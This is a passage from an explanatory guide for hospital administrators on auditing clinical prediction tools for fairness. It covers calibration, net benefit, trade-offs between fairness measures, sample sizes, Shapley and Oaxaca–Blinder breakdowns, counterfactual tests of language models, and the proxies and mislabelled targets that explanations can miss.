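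Poor calibration leads to too much or too little treatment, even when no flag is involved, because doctors and patients act on the number. Chakradeo and colleagues cite the widely known Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes, which underestimated the risk of Black Americans and overestimated that of white Americans. Comparing total predicted and observed cases can miss such errors when overestimates at one end of the scale cancel underestimates at the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends a graph of predicted against observed risk. Some scores, including Epic's sepsis score, are not probabilities, so a hospital can't compare them directly with outcomes. It can still count how many patients in each band of scores developed sepsis and check whether the same score means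 the same risk in each group.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

None of these four measures shows whether a group is better off with the tool than without it. Net benefit does, by putting correct flags and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (correct flags − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) ÷ number of patients

Here t is the threshold, expressed as a risk. A hospital that acts at a risk of 20% is willing to treat five people to reach one who has the condition, so it accepts four false alarms for each correct flag. Each false alarm therefore counts a quarter as much as a correct flag. Van Calster and his colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that removes a cancer. The threshold should come from a medical judgement of this kind,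 and they advise against choosing it to maximise a statistic.

In group A, the invented tool's net benefit is (560 − 160) ÷ 8,000, or 5.0%, which is as good as finding five cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. In group B, it is (180 − 30) ÷ 2,000, or 7.5%. Flagging nobody would have a net benefit of zero in both groups, while flagging everybody would have a net benefit of −12.5% in group A and zero in group B. The tool therefore does more good than harm in both groups. A negative figure for one group would be a reason to stop using the tool for those patients, even if it did well on average.

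Group B has the higher net benefit, even though the tool's sensitivity is lower there, because it has twice as many cases to find and net benefit can never exceed the condition's frequency. The tool achieves half of the possible benefit in group A (5 out of 10) and three-eighths in group B (7.5 out of 20). Dividing net benefit by the condition's frequency in this way makes groups easier to compare, although, as Van Calster and his colleagues note, some decision scientists object that it discards information about how much the condition matters.

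Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a different correction. They start from the share of the group that does not have the condition and add the net benefit, scaled by how well the treatment works. If treatment removes half the harm, group A goes from 90 to 92.5 on a scale of 100 and group B from 80 to 83.75, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.75. A tool can therefore miss more cases in the worse-off group and still narrow the difference in health, although a better-calibrated tool would probably narrow it further.

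The researchers tried this measure on a model that picks people for a diabetes prevention programme, using data from 477,558 UK Biobank participants. With no programme, white participants scored 9,801 out of 10,000, and Asian participants, who had higher rates of diabetes, scored 9,380. Choosing people with a model that included ethnicity raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk, which removed more than half of their gain. The researchers also simulated sending a random 5% of people to the programme, which narrowed the gap between the two groups, but only by leaving both worse off.

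### Why the measures conflict

The invented tool also passes a test that many people would try first, comparing how often it flags group A and group B. It flags 15% of each group, which statisticians call statistical parity. But the condition is twice as common in group B, so that group gets half as many flags per case as group A.

Published tolerances don't settle whether a tool serves one group worse. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) tested a model of postpartum depression before a health system put it into use. Following earlier studies, they accepted differences of up to 10 percentage points between white and non-white patients in sensitivity or positive predictive value, and a ratio of flag rates between 0.8 and 1.25. By those limits, the invented tool passes on flag rates but fails on sensitivity, with a 25-point gap against group B, and on positive predictive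 value, with a 13-point gap in group B's favour.

One might ask for a tool that is equal on every measure. When a condition is more common in one group than in another, no realistic tool can be, and the proof came out of a dispute about criminal courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that one followed from the other. Writing p for the condition's frequency in a group, FPR for the false-positive rate and PPV for the positive predictive value:

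FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The formula follows from counting patients. Multiplying p by the sensitivity gives the cases caught as a share of all patients. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the false alarms, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of well people who are falsely flagged.

Suppose the vendor rebuilds the invented tool to have a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 50% in both groups. In group A, it catches 480 of the 800 cases and raises 480 false alarms among 7,200 healthy patients, a false-positive rate of 6.7%. In group B, it catches 240 of the 400 cases and raises 240 false alarms among 1,600 healthy patients, a rate of 15%. A healthy person in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged. If the vendor instead sets sensitivity at 60% and the false-positive rate at 10% in both groups, the positive predictive value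 becomes 40% in group A and 60% in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk estimates, with no threshold involved. They considered three requirements: that the estimates are calibrated in each group, that people with the condition get the same average estimate in both groups, and that people without it do too. Call those two averages x and y. In a calibrated tool, the average estimate in a group equals the condition's frequency there, so the two groups give

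0.10 = 0.10x + 0.90y

0.20 = 0.20x + 0.80y

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which describes a tool that is certain and correct about everyone. All three requirements can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those two cases. The result applies to any way of producing the estimates, so a hospital can't avoid it by replacing the tool with a doctor's judgement.

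A critic can therefore find some measure on which almost any tool treats two groups unequally, and a vendor can often find one on which it treats them alike. But the theorem does not make every gap unavoidable. Frequencies of 10% and 20% make some inequality unavoidable in the invented tool, but they don't require it to understate group B's risk by 30%. That is an ordinary error that the vendor can correct. Correcting it would push more of group B's patients over the threshold, which would raise both sensitivity and false alarms.

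Correcting calibration will not reliably equalise the error rates, though. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested methods for auditing clinical risk models on synthetic data with built-in disparities. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group made the estimates more accurate but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs.

### How many patients does a comparison need?

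The 45% sensitivity in group B was measured on 400 cases. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion s measured on n cases is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), or about 5 percentage points here. The true figure is probably between 40% and 50%, far below group A's 70%. At a smaller hospital with 40 cases, the margin would be about 15 points, and the true figure could be from 30% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

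The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients with the condition, and even a large group can have few of them. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of the stays of patients under 34 in the Boston network, so a hospital with similar patients would need about 5,700 such stays to collect 40 cases. Because the group includes many patients without sepsis, an audit can give it a precise false-positive rate but a nearly useless sensitivity estimate.

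A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not establish that a tool works equally well for both groups. If the true sensitivity were 70% in group A and 60% in group B, a test with 40 cases in group B would usually miss the gap. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the audit checked the wrong variables, or that the group was too small, and that the reported result is the same in each case. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two kinds of model across 156 groups of patients, only 57 of which were large enough for an adequate test.

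When a group is very small, the data can rarely show whether a tool is fair to it, so the conclusion depends on what the hospital presumes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the reverse. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 55% and measures 45% in a group with 40 cases. It could not show either that the tool met the standard or that it failed. An administrator who has not chosen a presumption beforehand is likely to act as an optimist by default, because the audit will report no proven problem and the tool will stay in use.

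The purchaser has good reason to be pessimistic, because the vendor can collect more cases than any one customer can. Epic's sepsis model runs in hundreds of hospitals, which together see many young patients with sepsis. However, a pooled figure could hide a hospital where the model fails, since the four health systems that tested it needed quite different thresholds. A hospital can also combine several years of its own records, as long as the tool did not change during that time.

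Testing many groups can produce false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a hospital that tests 20 groups should expect about one statistically significant difference even if the tool treats them all alike. One practical example is a recent audit of a model that predicts death within 30 days of entering intensive care. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, the paper that describes the model, flagged five groups of patients for attention.

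The paper reports a gap of 2.4 percentage points between predicted and observed deaths among 895 Black patients, and a gap of 3.0 points in the opposite direction among 1,826 patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown. It flags both groups for recalibration before any use of the model. However, the analysis did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and the margins of error for the smaller groups overlapped the overall result. An administrator could treat the flagged groups as ones to check again with new data.

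A tool may work acceptably for women, for Black patients and for people over 80, and still fail Black women over 80. Few hospitals have enough patients in that group with any one condition to find out.

### Start from what the flag leads to

No tool can be equal across groups on every measure, so someone has to decide which inequality matters most. That depends on what happens to patients after they are flagged and who is harmed when a flag is wrong.

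When a flag brings scarce help, such as a place in a care programme or a nurse's visit after discharge, the serious error is leaving out a patient who needed it, so the measure to compare between groups is sensitivity. Roy and colleagues reach this conclusion for tools that predict hospital readmission. A missed patient goes home without support, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time, and the patients most likely to be readmitted often already have the least support. In the invented example, a patient in group A who needs the programme has a 70% chance of being offered it, compared with 45% in group B.

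When places are limited, they also have to be divided between groups, and giving more to one leaves fewer for others. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied this choice using a model that selects people for lung cancer scans, when the health service can scan only 3% of the population. They varied how many of the scans went to the most deprived fifth of people. Across the reasonable options, the benefit to the whole population differed by only 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth differed by 4.2. Favouring the most deprived fifth hardly reduced the overall benefit in this case, though the trade-off might be steeper in another programme. An administrator can ask an analyst for the same calculation before setting a threshold.

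When a flag leads to something unwelcome, such as an invasive test, a double-booked appointment or an assessment for involuntary commitment, the main concern is patients who are flagged wrongly. The measure to compare between groups is then the false-positive rate, alongside positive predictive value. By this standard, the invented tool treats group A slightly worse, because it wrongly flags 8.9% of that group's healthy patients, compared with 7.5% in group B. The tool's scores are the same as before, and only the consequence of a flag is different.

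For bedside sepsis alarms, Roy and colleagues recommend comparing groups' rates of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because delayed treatment can kill and a false alarm usually cannot. Without a fixed alarm rate, a tool could reach high sensitivity in every group by going off constantly. Positive predictive value by group is also worth watching, in case staff learn that alarms for some patients are usually wrong.

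Calibration matters most when a doctor and patient use the predicted risk itself, for instance to decide on a statin, and particularly near the risk level at which treatment starts. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) chose calibration for their method of finding groups that a risk model serves badly, but noted that the right measure depends on the clinical use.

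A health system applied this reasoning to its postpartum depression model. A flag would prompt patient education, a referral to a social worker or lifestyle advice, none of which is likely to hurt a patient who doesn't need it, so Liu and colleagues prioritized sensitivity and kept the threshold low. Their audit had two weaknesses that are easy to miss. It compared white patients with all other patients combined, so the average could hide a failure in one minority group. Also, the hospital's records showed depression in 9.8% of patients in 2019, while published estimates range from 14% to 20%, so the sensitivity figure probably covers only patients whose depression somebody had noticed and treated.

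A hospital that uses one score for two purposes should compare groups separately for each. If it uses the score both to offer extra visits and to decide who gets an invasive test, it should compare sensitivity for the visits and false positive rates for the test.

### What recent guidance recommends

The main reporting standard for clinical prediction models, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), recommends that studies report a model's performance in key groups, with confidence intervals, and any steps the developers took to make it fair. It does not specify which performance measure to use. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that researchers should look for groups in which a model predicts poorly, and not only report where it does well. A purchaser can use both papers as a list of what to request from a vendor.

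Guidance on the measures themselves is more opinionated, and it is cool towards the figures that administrators are most likely to see. Van Calster and colleagues recommend four items:

- the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it
- a calibration graph
- net benefit
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition

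They would report sensitivity and positive predictive value only as additions, because a model with worse risk estimates can score higher on them. When they corrected the ovarian tumour model's estimates, which had been too low, calibration improved and sensitivity rose, but specificity and positive predictive value fell. A hospital that judged the two versions by positive predictive value would have kept the one with the worse estimates.

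Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) applied this thinking to fairness in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They found 63 fairness measures in 42 articles. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, the subgroup net benefit proposed by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, measured whether decisions improve. Matos and colleagues recommend that measure where there is a clear clinical rationale, and comparing the AUROC between groups if calibration is also reported. They advise caution with differences in sensitivity or positive predictive value, and advise against "equalised odds", which combines the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate. One common version of equalised odds gives 25 points for the invented tool, which doesn't show whether group B suffers from missed cases or false alarms.

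They are cautious about sensitivity mainly because researchers often pick thresholds arbitrarily. That objection is weaker for a hospital, where a tool already uses a particular threshold to decide who gets flagged. Administrators should still see sensitivity and positive predictive value for each group, at the current threshold and any alternative under discussion, with the number of cases beside each figure. Calibration and net benefit then help show whether a gap comes from errors in the risk estimates or from the threshold.

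Matos and colleagues also argue for setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. With the invented tool, a vendor could equalise sensitivity by raising group A's threshold until the tool caught only 45% of that group's cases too. It would then miss another 200 patients in group A and find nobody new in group B. Under a minimum of, say, 60% in every group, that change would make the tool fail in both groups, and the vendor could pass only by finding more of group B's cases.

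Measures that compare flags with outcomes assume that the records are right about who was ill. Where that is doubtful, Matos and colleagues suggest comparing flag rates, which they say might have exposed the care-management score earlier. A plain comparison probably would not have, because Black patients were about 12% of the patients in that study and nearly 18% of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment, so the score would have seemed to favour them. The disparity appears only among equally ill patients, for example when comparing the flag rates of Black and white patients who each have four chronic conditions. Matos and colleagues recommend this version, which they call conditional statistical parity, when a legitimate factor such as other illnesses explains part of the difference. It requires a record of illness that is separate from the label, such as blood tests, which is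 often the hardest part of the audit to obtain.

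## What can explanation methods add to those figures?

A hospital that measures a sensitivity of 70% in one group and 45% in another still doesn't know what to fix. The vendor may have chosen a poor label, or one input may mean different things in the two groups. The hospital's data feed may be faulty, or one group may contain more patients whose illness is hard to predict. Researchers have several ways to narrow down the cause, and the best known began as a way to explain a single patient's score.

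### Dividing one patient's score

Feature attribution explains a model's output by dividing it among the input variables. The usual method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a clinical model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between a patient's score and the average score.

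A hypothetical sepsis tool estimates a risk of 10% for the average patient and 40% for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate (a blood test result that often rises in sepsis). The method splits the extra 30 points between the two inputs. With only the lactate result filled in, the estimate is 20%, and with only the blood pressure it is 16%. If lactate is added first, it gets 10 points and blood pressure gets the remaining 20. If blood pressure is added first, it gets 6 and lactate gets 24. Neither order is more correct, so the method averages the two results, which gives lactate 17 points and blood pressure 13.

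With n inputs, the average covers every possible order. Writing v(S) for the model's output when only the inputs in a set S are filled in, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is what i adds at that point. Most models can't run with blanks, so analysts commonly fill the missing inputs with other patients' values and average the results. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, and Epic's sepsis model has 66, so in practice software estimates the values or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

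When a score is a simple weighted sum, the formula reduces to the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average.

### From one patient to a gap between groups

SHAP is a popular program for calculating these values. An article in its documentation, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, uses them to compare groups. The contributions have the same units as the score and add up to it, so an analyst can average each input's contribution within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. These differences add up to the gap between the groups' average scores.

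For example, an insurer might calculate a care-management score as 0.5 × past cost + 0.3 × visits + 0.2 × diagnoses, with each input measured in standard deviations from the average of all patients.

| Input | Weight | Group B's average minus group A's | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cost | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| Visits | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 |
| Diagnoses | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.06 |
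| Whole score | | | −0.36 |

Group B scores 0.36 lower although its patients have more diagnoses, and past cost accounts for most of the gap. An administrator can now ask the vendor why a group with more recorded illness has cost less, and what the model was trained to predict. If it was trained to predict future cost, the large weight on past cost is probably justified, and the problem is the choice of future cost as the label.

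Dropping past cost, which looks like the quicker repair, would shrink the gap to −0.06 if the other weights stayed the same. But a vendor would normally retrain the model afterward, and if the label were still cost, some of the lost weight would move to visits. If the weight on visits rose to 0.6, the gap would be −0.18, half of the original.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, found this effect in a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they retrained the model so that sex no longer affected the output, the contribution of sex fell to zero. But the gap between men and women in average predicted probability fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points, because the contributions of marital status and family relationship had grown. The contributions must still add up to the gap, so a purchaser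 should ask for the total as well as the contribution of race or sex.

A breakdown of average scores explains a difference in scores, which may reflect a real difference in need between the two groups. Begley and colleagues showed that the same method works for other measures, including gaps among people who turned out to have the same outcome. A hospital worried about missed cases should therefore ask for a breakdown covering only the patients who had the condition, with a margin of error for small groups. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) develops statistical tests for which inputs contribute to a gap.

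A breakdown can also help to separate a bad input from a bad label. SHAP's article demonstrates this with simulated loans, where men and women are equally likely to default. In one simulation, the records understated women's job history and omitted some of their defaults. The two errors cancelled out, so average scores were about equal, but the breakdown showed two opposite contributions. It correctly assigned one to job history, but assigned the other to a shopping score that was accurate but correlated with sex. When the simulation added sex as an input, the shopping score's contribution moved to sex while job history's stayed where it was, which showed that the shopping score's contribution came from the error in the label. A vendor could run the same test on a copy of its model that includes race, built only for this purpose. The results will be harder to interpret with real data, partly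 because a breakdown looks the same whether an input is misrecorded or really differs between groups.

### What breakdowns have found in health data

*Explainable machine learning for health disparities* (Kambara, Chukka and colleagues, 2025) modelled type 2 diabetes among volunteers in All of Us, a large US research database. The average predicted risk was 41.5% for Black participants and 29.9% for white participants. Income accounted for 3.8 points of the difference, waist size for 3.1 and education for 2.2. The arithmetic is the same as in the care-management example, but here the gap in predictions reflected a gap in actual diagnoses, so it is not evidence that the model is biased. The breakdown also does not prove that higher incomes would lower the risk, because Shapley values describe correlations.

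In *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026) used Dutch general-practice records of 112,872 patients to predict hospital admission in the following year. Their main model missed 34.9% of admissions among patients with a non-Western migration background and 33.3% among Dutch patients, a gap that most administrators would ignore. To explain the misses, the researchers used cohort Shapley, a variant of the Shapley method that compares patients only with similar real patients and so avoids inventing implausible combinations of illnesses. A category of unstable chronic conditions contributed heavily to the missed cases. It covers many different illnesses, and the researchers could not rule out that doctors diagnose or code them differently in the two groups.

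The findings on cancer were more puzzling. In models fitted separately to each group, a cancer diagnosis raised the predicted risk of admission more for non-Western patients, perhaps because lower attendance at screening leads to later diagnosis. A single model for everyone should then underestimate those patients' risk, yet cancer contributed less to the missed cases in their group than among Dutch patients. The models were also weak, and fewer than one in five of the patients they flagged were later admitted. The researchers call the work exploratory. A hospital could use results like these to choose which records to check, but hardly to redesign a model.

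Some developers use Shapley values to argue that a model is fair. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, published in 2025, reports that most inputs had similar Shapley values across racial and ethnic groups and treats this as support for the model's fairness. The support is weak because a model can use an input the same way for every group even when the input or the label is skewed.

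### Gaps in what people decide

Staff decisions come with no model to run, but a related calculation can divide a gap in decisions or outcomes. Economists devised the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to study wages. The analyst fits a separate weighted sum to each group and splits the gap between them:

gap = (B's average inputs − A's average inputs) × A's weights + B's average inputs × (B's weights − A's weights)

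The "explained" part of the gap comes from differences between the two groups in the measured factors, and the "unexplained" part arises because the same factors go with different results in each group. The care-management score used one set of weights for everybody, so its unexplained part was zero.

Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, applied this to decisions about who joined the liver transplant list at one California centre. A language model extracted 23 social and psychological factors from the evaluation notes of 3,704 patients, agreeing with expert readers about 86% of the time. The centre listed Asian patients more often than average. Liver health explained 36.8% of that gap, the social and psychological factors 42.6%, and all the measured factors together 94.6%. The centre listed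 patients of unknown or undisclosed race less often than average, and the same factors explained only 10.8% of that gap.

An unexplained gap is a reason to look further, and it may come from something nobody measured. *Pre-Deployment Audit of Actionability and Equity in Severe Tooth Loss Prediction*, a 2026 study that uses the same decomposition, warns against treating the unexplained part as an estimate of discrimination. An explained gap can also be unfair. In the liver study, women were 38% more likely than the average patient to have no identified caregiver, and patients without one were less likely to be listed. A hospital can help patients find a caregiver. It could also use the decomposition on its own care programme to examine why staff enrolled some flagged patients and not others.

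### Changing only who the patient is

Omar and colleagues' experiment with emergency cases was a counterfactual test, in which the tester changes only the patient's description, such as the stated race, sex or insurance, and compares the outputs. The method suits language models because their input includes notes with such details. It suits conventional scores less well. For example, the care-management model had no data on race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score.

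The pairs need careful construction. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) ran each emergency case without any social information, then again with a single added phrase, such as one saying the patient was uninsured or needed an interpreter, and left the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. *DeVisE* (2025) generated 166,731 altered versions of real admission notes and used text-comparison software to check that each edit had changed only the intended detail. It also altered vital signs, so a tester can compare a model's reaction to a patient's ethnicity with its reaction to a dangerous blood pressure.

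Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, refined the method further. An explicit racial label may prompt a guarded answer, so they also ran versions that signalled identity only through the patient's name. They used two names for each group, since a single name may carry its own associations. Each comparison used the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Across 24 combinations of model and settings, they found no racial or sex difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the share of responses giving the same white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. They therefore advise testing each version exactly as staff will use it.

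Rerunning the unaltered notes matters more for some decisions than others. Young and Matthews cite an earlier experiment in which a clinical language model changed its answer to an identical case in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned controlled drugs.

A hospital might alter the patient's race in 300 notes and find that the recommendation changes in 36 of them. If 30 also change when staff rerun the original notes, the 36 changes are weak evidence of bias. Their direction may still matter. Random changes should split about evenly between more treatment and less, so a split of 19 to 17 would be consistent with chance, while 32 to 4 would be strong evidence of bias.

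Clinicians should decide beforehand which details should matter. A patient's sex is relevant to abdominal pain because it changes the likely causes, but insurance status is irrelevant to whether the pain is an emergency. If an irrelevant detail changes the advice, the hospital can ask the vendor for a correction, remove the detail from the text before the model receives it, or leave the feature switched off.

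### Searching for the patients a tool fails

Unlike the methods so far, which start from groups or characteristics that somebody has chosen to compare, an automated search starts from the model's errors. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tested a search called AFISP on 60,998 hospital stays, using their own imitation of a model that predicts when ward patients will deteriorate. They gave AFISP 91 characteristics, mostly illnesses, along with age, sex and details of the admission. AFISP first found the tenth of patients on whom the model was likely to do worst. It then looked for rules of up to three characteristics that picked out those patients, and kept the rules that passed a statistical test corrected for the number of comparisons.

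The search found 13 groups. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 among 562 patients with anaemia and lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups combined several characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them. The search could not have described a group by race or language because neither was on the list of characteristics. When the researchers retrained the model with more patients from the worst-served group, its performance for that group improved.

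A search for disparities between groups of patients can work without demographic records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to recognise enlarged hearts. A program then sorted the test images into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race or the presence of a chest tube.

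Part of that wider range arises because the program used the model's own predictions to form the groups. In the worst group, the model labeled nearly every heart as enlarged, which guarantees a high sensitivity and many false alarms. The groups were more closely related to how staff had taken the X-ray, and to tubes and other devices in the picture, than to the patient's race or sex. Some groups had no clear description. Two groups with similar profiles differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and the researchers suggest that specialists examine such images for features missing from the records.

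To guard against gaps that arise by chance, analysts can estimate how large the gaps would be if group membership were random. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, did this for two published models, one of bleeding linked to antidepressants and one of stroke. Combining race and gender revealed larger gaps than either did alone, but most of these gaps were no larger than random membership would produce. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* presents its results as a guide to what to investigate next.

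### Tracing a gap to its cause

Once a hospital knows which group a tool fails, it can look for the cause. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, moved a model that predicts readmission from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves mainly poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients.

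Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sizeable group has lost accuracy. It then separates two possible reasons: the new hospital may have a different mix of patients, or similar patients may have different outcomes. Finally, it tests which input could account for each. The number of emergency visits ranked first for both, which often means that the input's meaning has changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted emergency visits from their records differently. Once they corrected this, the change in patient mix no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group. The correction did not require a new model, but a vendor that had looked only at average accuracy might have retrained the whole model.

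The cause may instead be the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant et al., 2025) introduces AEquity, which estimates how many patients from each group a model would need to learn a given label. A large difference between groups suggests that the label describes different kinds of patient in each. With 1,024 patients, 3% of a care-management dataset, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was the number of chronic conditions. The researchers already knew from earlier work which label was better, so a dataset where nobody knows would be a harder test. When the label seems sound, the same estimates indicate whether to collect more data from one group. Using them to guide data collection for chest X-rays narrowed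 performance gaps by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

A performance gap between groups can also come from the mix of patients in each. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model of long-term opioid use after surgery whose AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients. Black patients varied more in their pain and other illnesses, which makes high and low risks easier to tell apart. When the researchers matched each Black patient to one or two similar white patients, the AUROC for white patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant, though the smaller sample must be part of the reason, since more than half of the gap remained. The original figures therefore do not prove that the model favoured Black patients.

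### What a hospital needs, and what it can do with the result

| Method | Needed from the vendor | Needed from patient records | Demographic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley breakdown of a gap | A way to run the model on altered inputs, or the finished breakdown | The model's inputs, and outcomes if the gap concerns missed cases | Required |
| Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition | Nothing | Decisions or outcomes, and the factors that might explain them | Required |
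| Counterfactual test | A way to submit test cases | Real or invented notes | None, because the tester writes the details in |
| Search for badly served groups | Stored scores, and for some methods the images | Outcomes and a list of characteristics | Useful but not essential |
| Label check (AEquity) | Nothing, if the hospital holds suitable data | Inputs and several possible labels | Required |

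A hospital without its own analysts can ask the vendor to run the analysis, and it has the most leverage before it signs the contract. If past spending or visits dominate a breakdown, the administrator should ask for results measured against a health outcome and for a version of the model trained on one. If the cause is an input that the hospital records differently, its staff can correct the data feed. Dropping an input or retraining the model is the vendor's job. The hospital should then recalculate the subgroup figures, because the breakdown can improve without the tool catching more of the patients it was missing.

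Until the tool is fixed, the hospital may have to stop using it for the affected patients and go back to how staff treated them before. If a gap is large and the vendor will neither investigate it nor let the hospital do so, the administrator has good grounds to refuse the tool.

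## Which biases do explanations miss?

Vendors that agree to explain a tool usually send a list of its inputs, ranked by how much each affects the score. Even an accurate list may not show that the tool is biased.

### The wrong label

Shapley attributions are calculated only from the model's outputs. They divide up whatever the model predicts, so they can't show whether the developers chose the right thing to predict.

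A list of a model's most influential inputs can miss bias that comes from what the model was trained to predict. A vendor could train two care-management models on the same records, one to predict each patient's cost next year and the other to predict illness. Diagnoses, hospital stays and medicines help to predict both, so they would probably top both lists, and a doctor would find either list sensible. But when Obermeyer and his colleagues compared models trained to predict cost and illness, the Black share of the highest-ranked patients was nearly twice as large with the illness model.

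A breakdown by group could have revealed the problem, because past spending would account for much of the gap. But this only works if one of the model's inputs resembles its label. The breakdown would not reveal the problem in a cost model that used only diagnoses and medicines. Asking the vendor what the model predicts is quicker.

### Proxies that share the credit

Leaving race out of a model does not remove information about race from its other inputs. The values of patients' vital signs can be enough for a model to learn race or ethnicity, according to *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025). A feature attribution may fail to reveal such proxies because it splits the credit for a prediction among them.

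Two hypothetical versions of a care-programme score both give group B lower scores than group A. One version uses postcode. The other also uses insurance type, usual clinic and distance to the hospital, which in this area carry nearly the same information as postcode.

| Input | Contribution to the gap, one proxy | Contribution to the gap, four proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −0.40 | −0.10 |
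| Type of insurance | not used | −0.10 |
| Usual clinic | not used | −0.10 |
| Distance to hospital | not used | −0.10 |
| Age | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Number of medicines | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Whole score | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The two versions treat group B equally badly. In the version with one proxy, postcode ranks first, and an administrator would ask about it. In the other, age and number of medicines rank first and second, so a vendor that reported only the top two inputs would leave out every proxy. An analyst can correct for this by adding up the contributions of correlated inputs before ranking them.

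The way a model divides weight among such inputs can also change each time the vendor retrains it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. Equally good models can differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on, so one version may rely more on postcode and the next on insurance type. A faithful ranking would have to reverse the order of the two inputs between versions, so it would not be stable. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by treating the two inputs as tied, which leaves it incomplete.

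When the two inputs are interchangeable, chance decides which ranks higher. An audit that checks whether postcode is a leading driver could therefore pass one version of a tool and fail the next, although both treat patients almost identically. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models reduced reversals to below 1%, though probably only the vendor could train that many. Averaging also leaves each of the four proxies with its small share, so the analyst still has to add up the shares.

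Under the theorem, an attribution can still correctly describe a single fixed model that a hospital runs. The ranking of inputs is steadier when one input clearly carries more information than the others.

### Race in medical images

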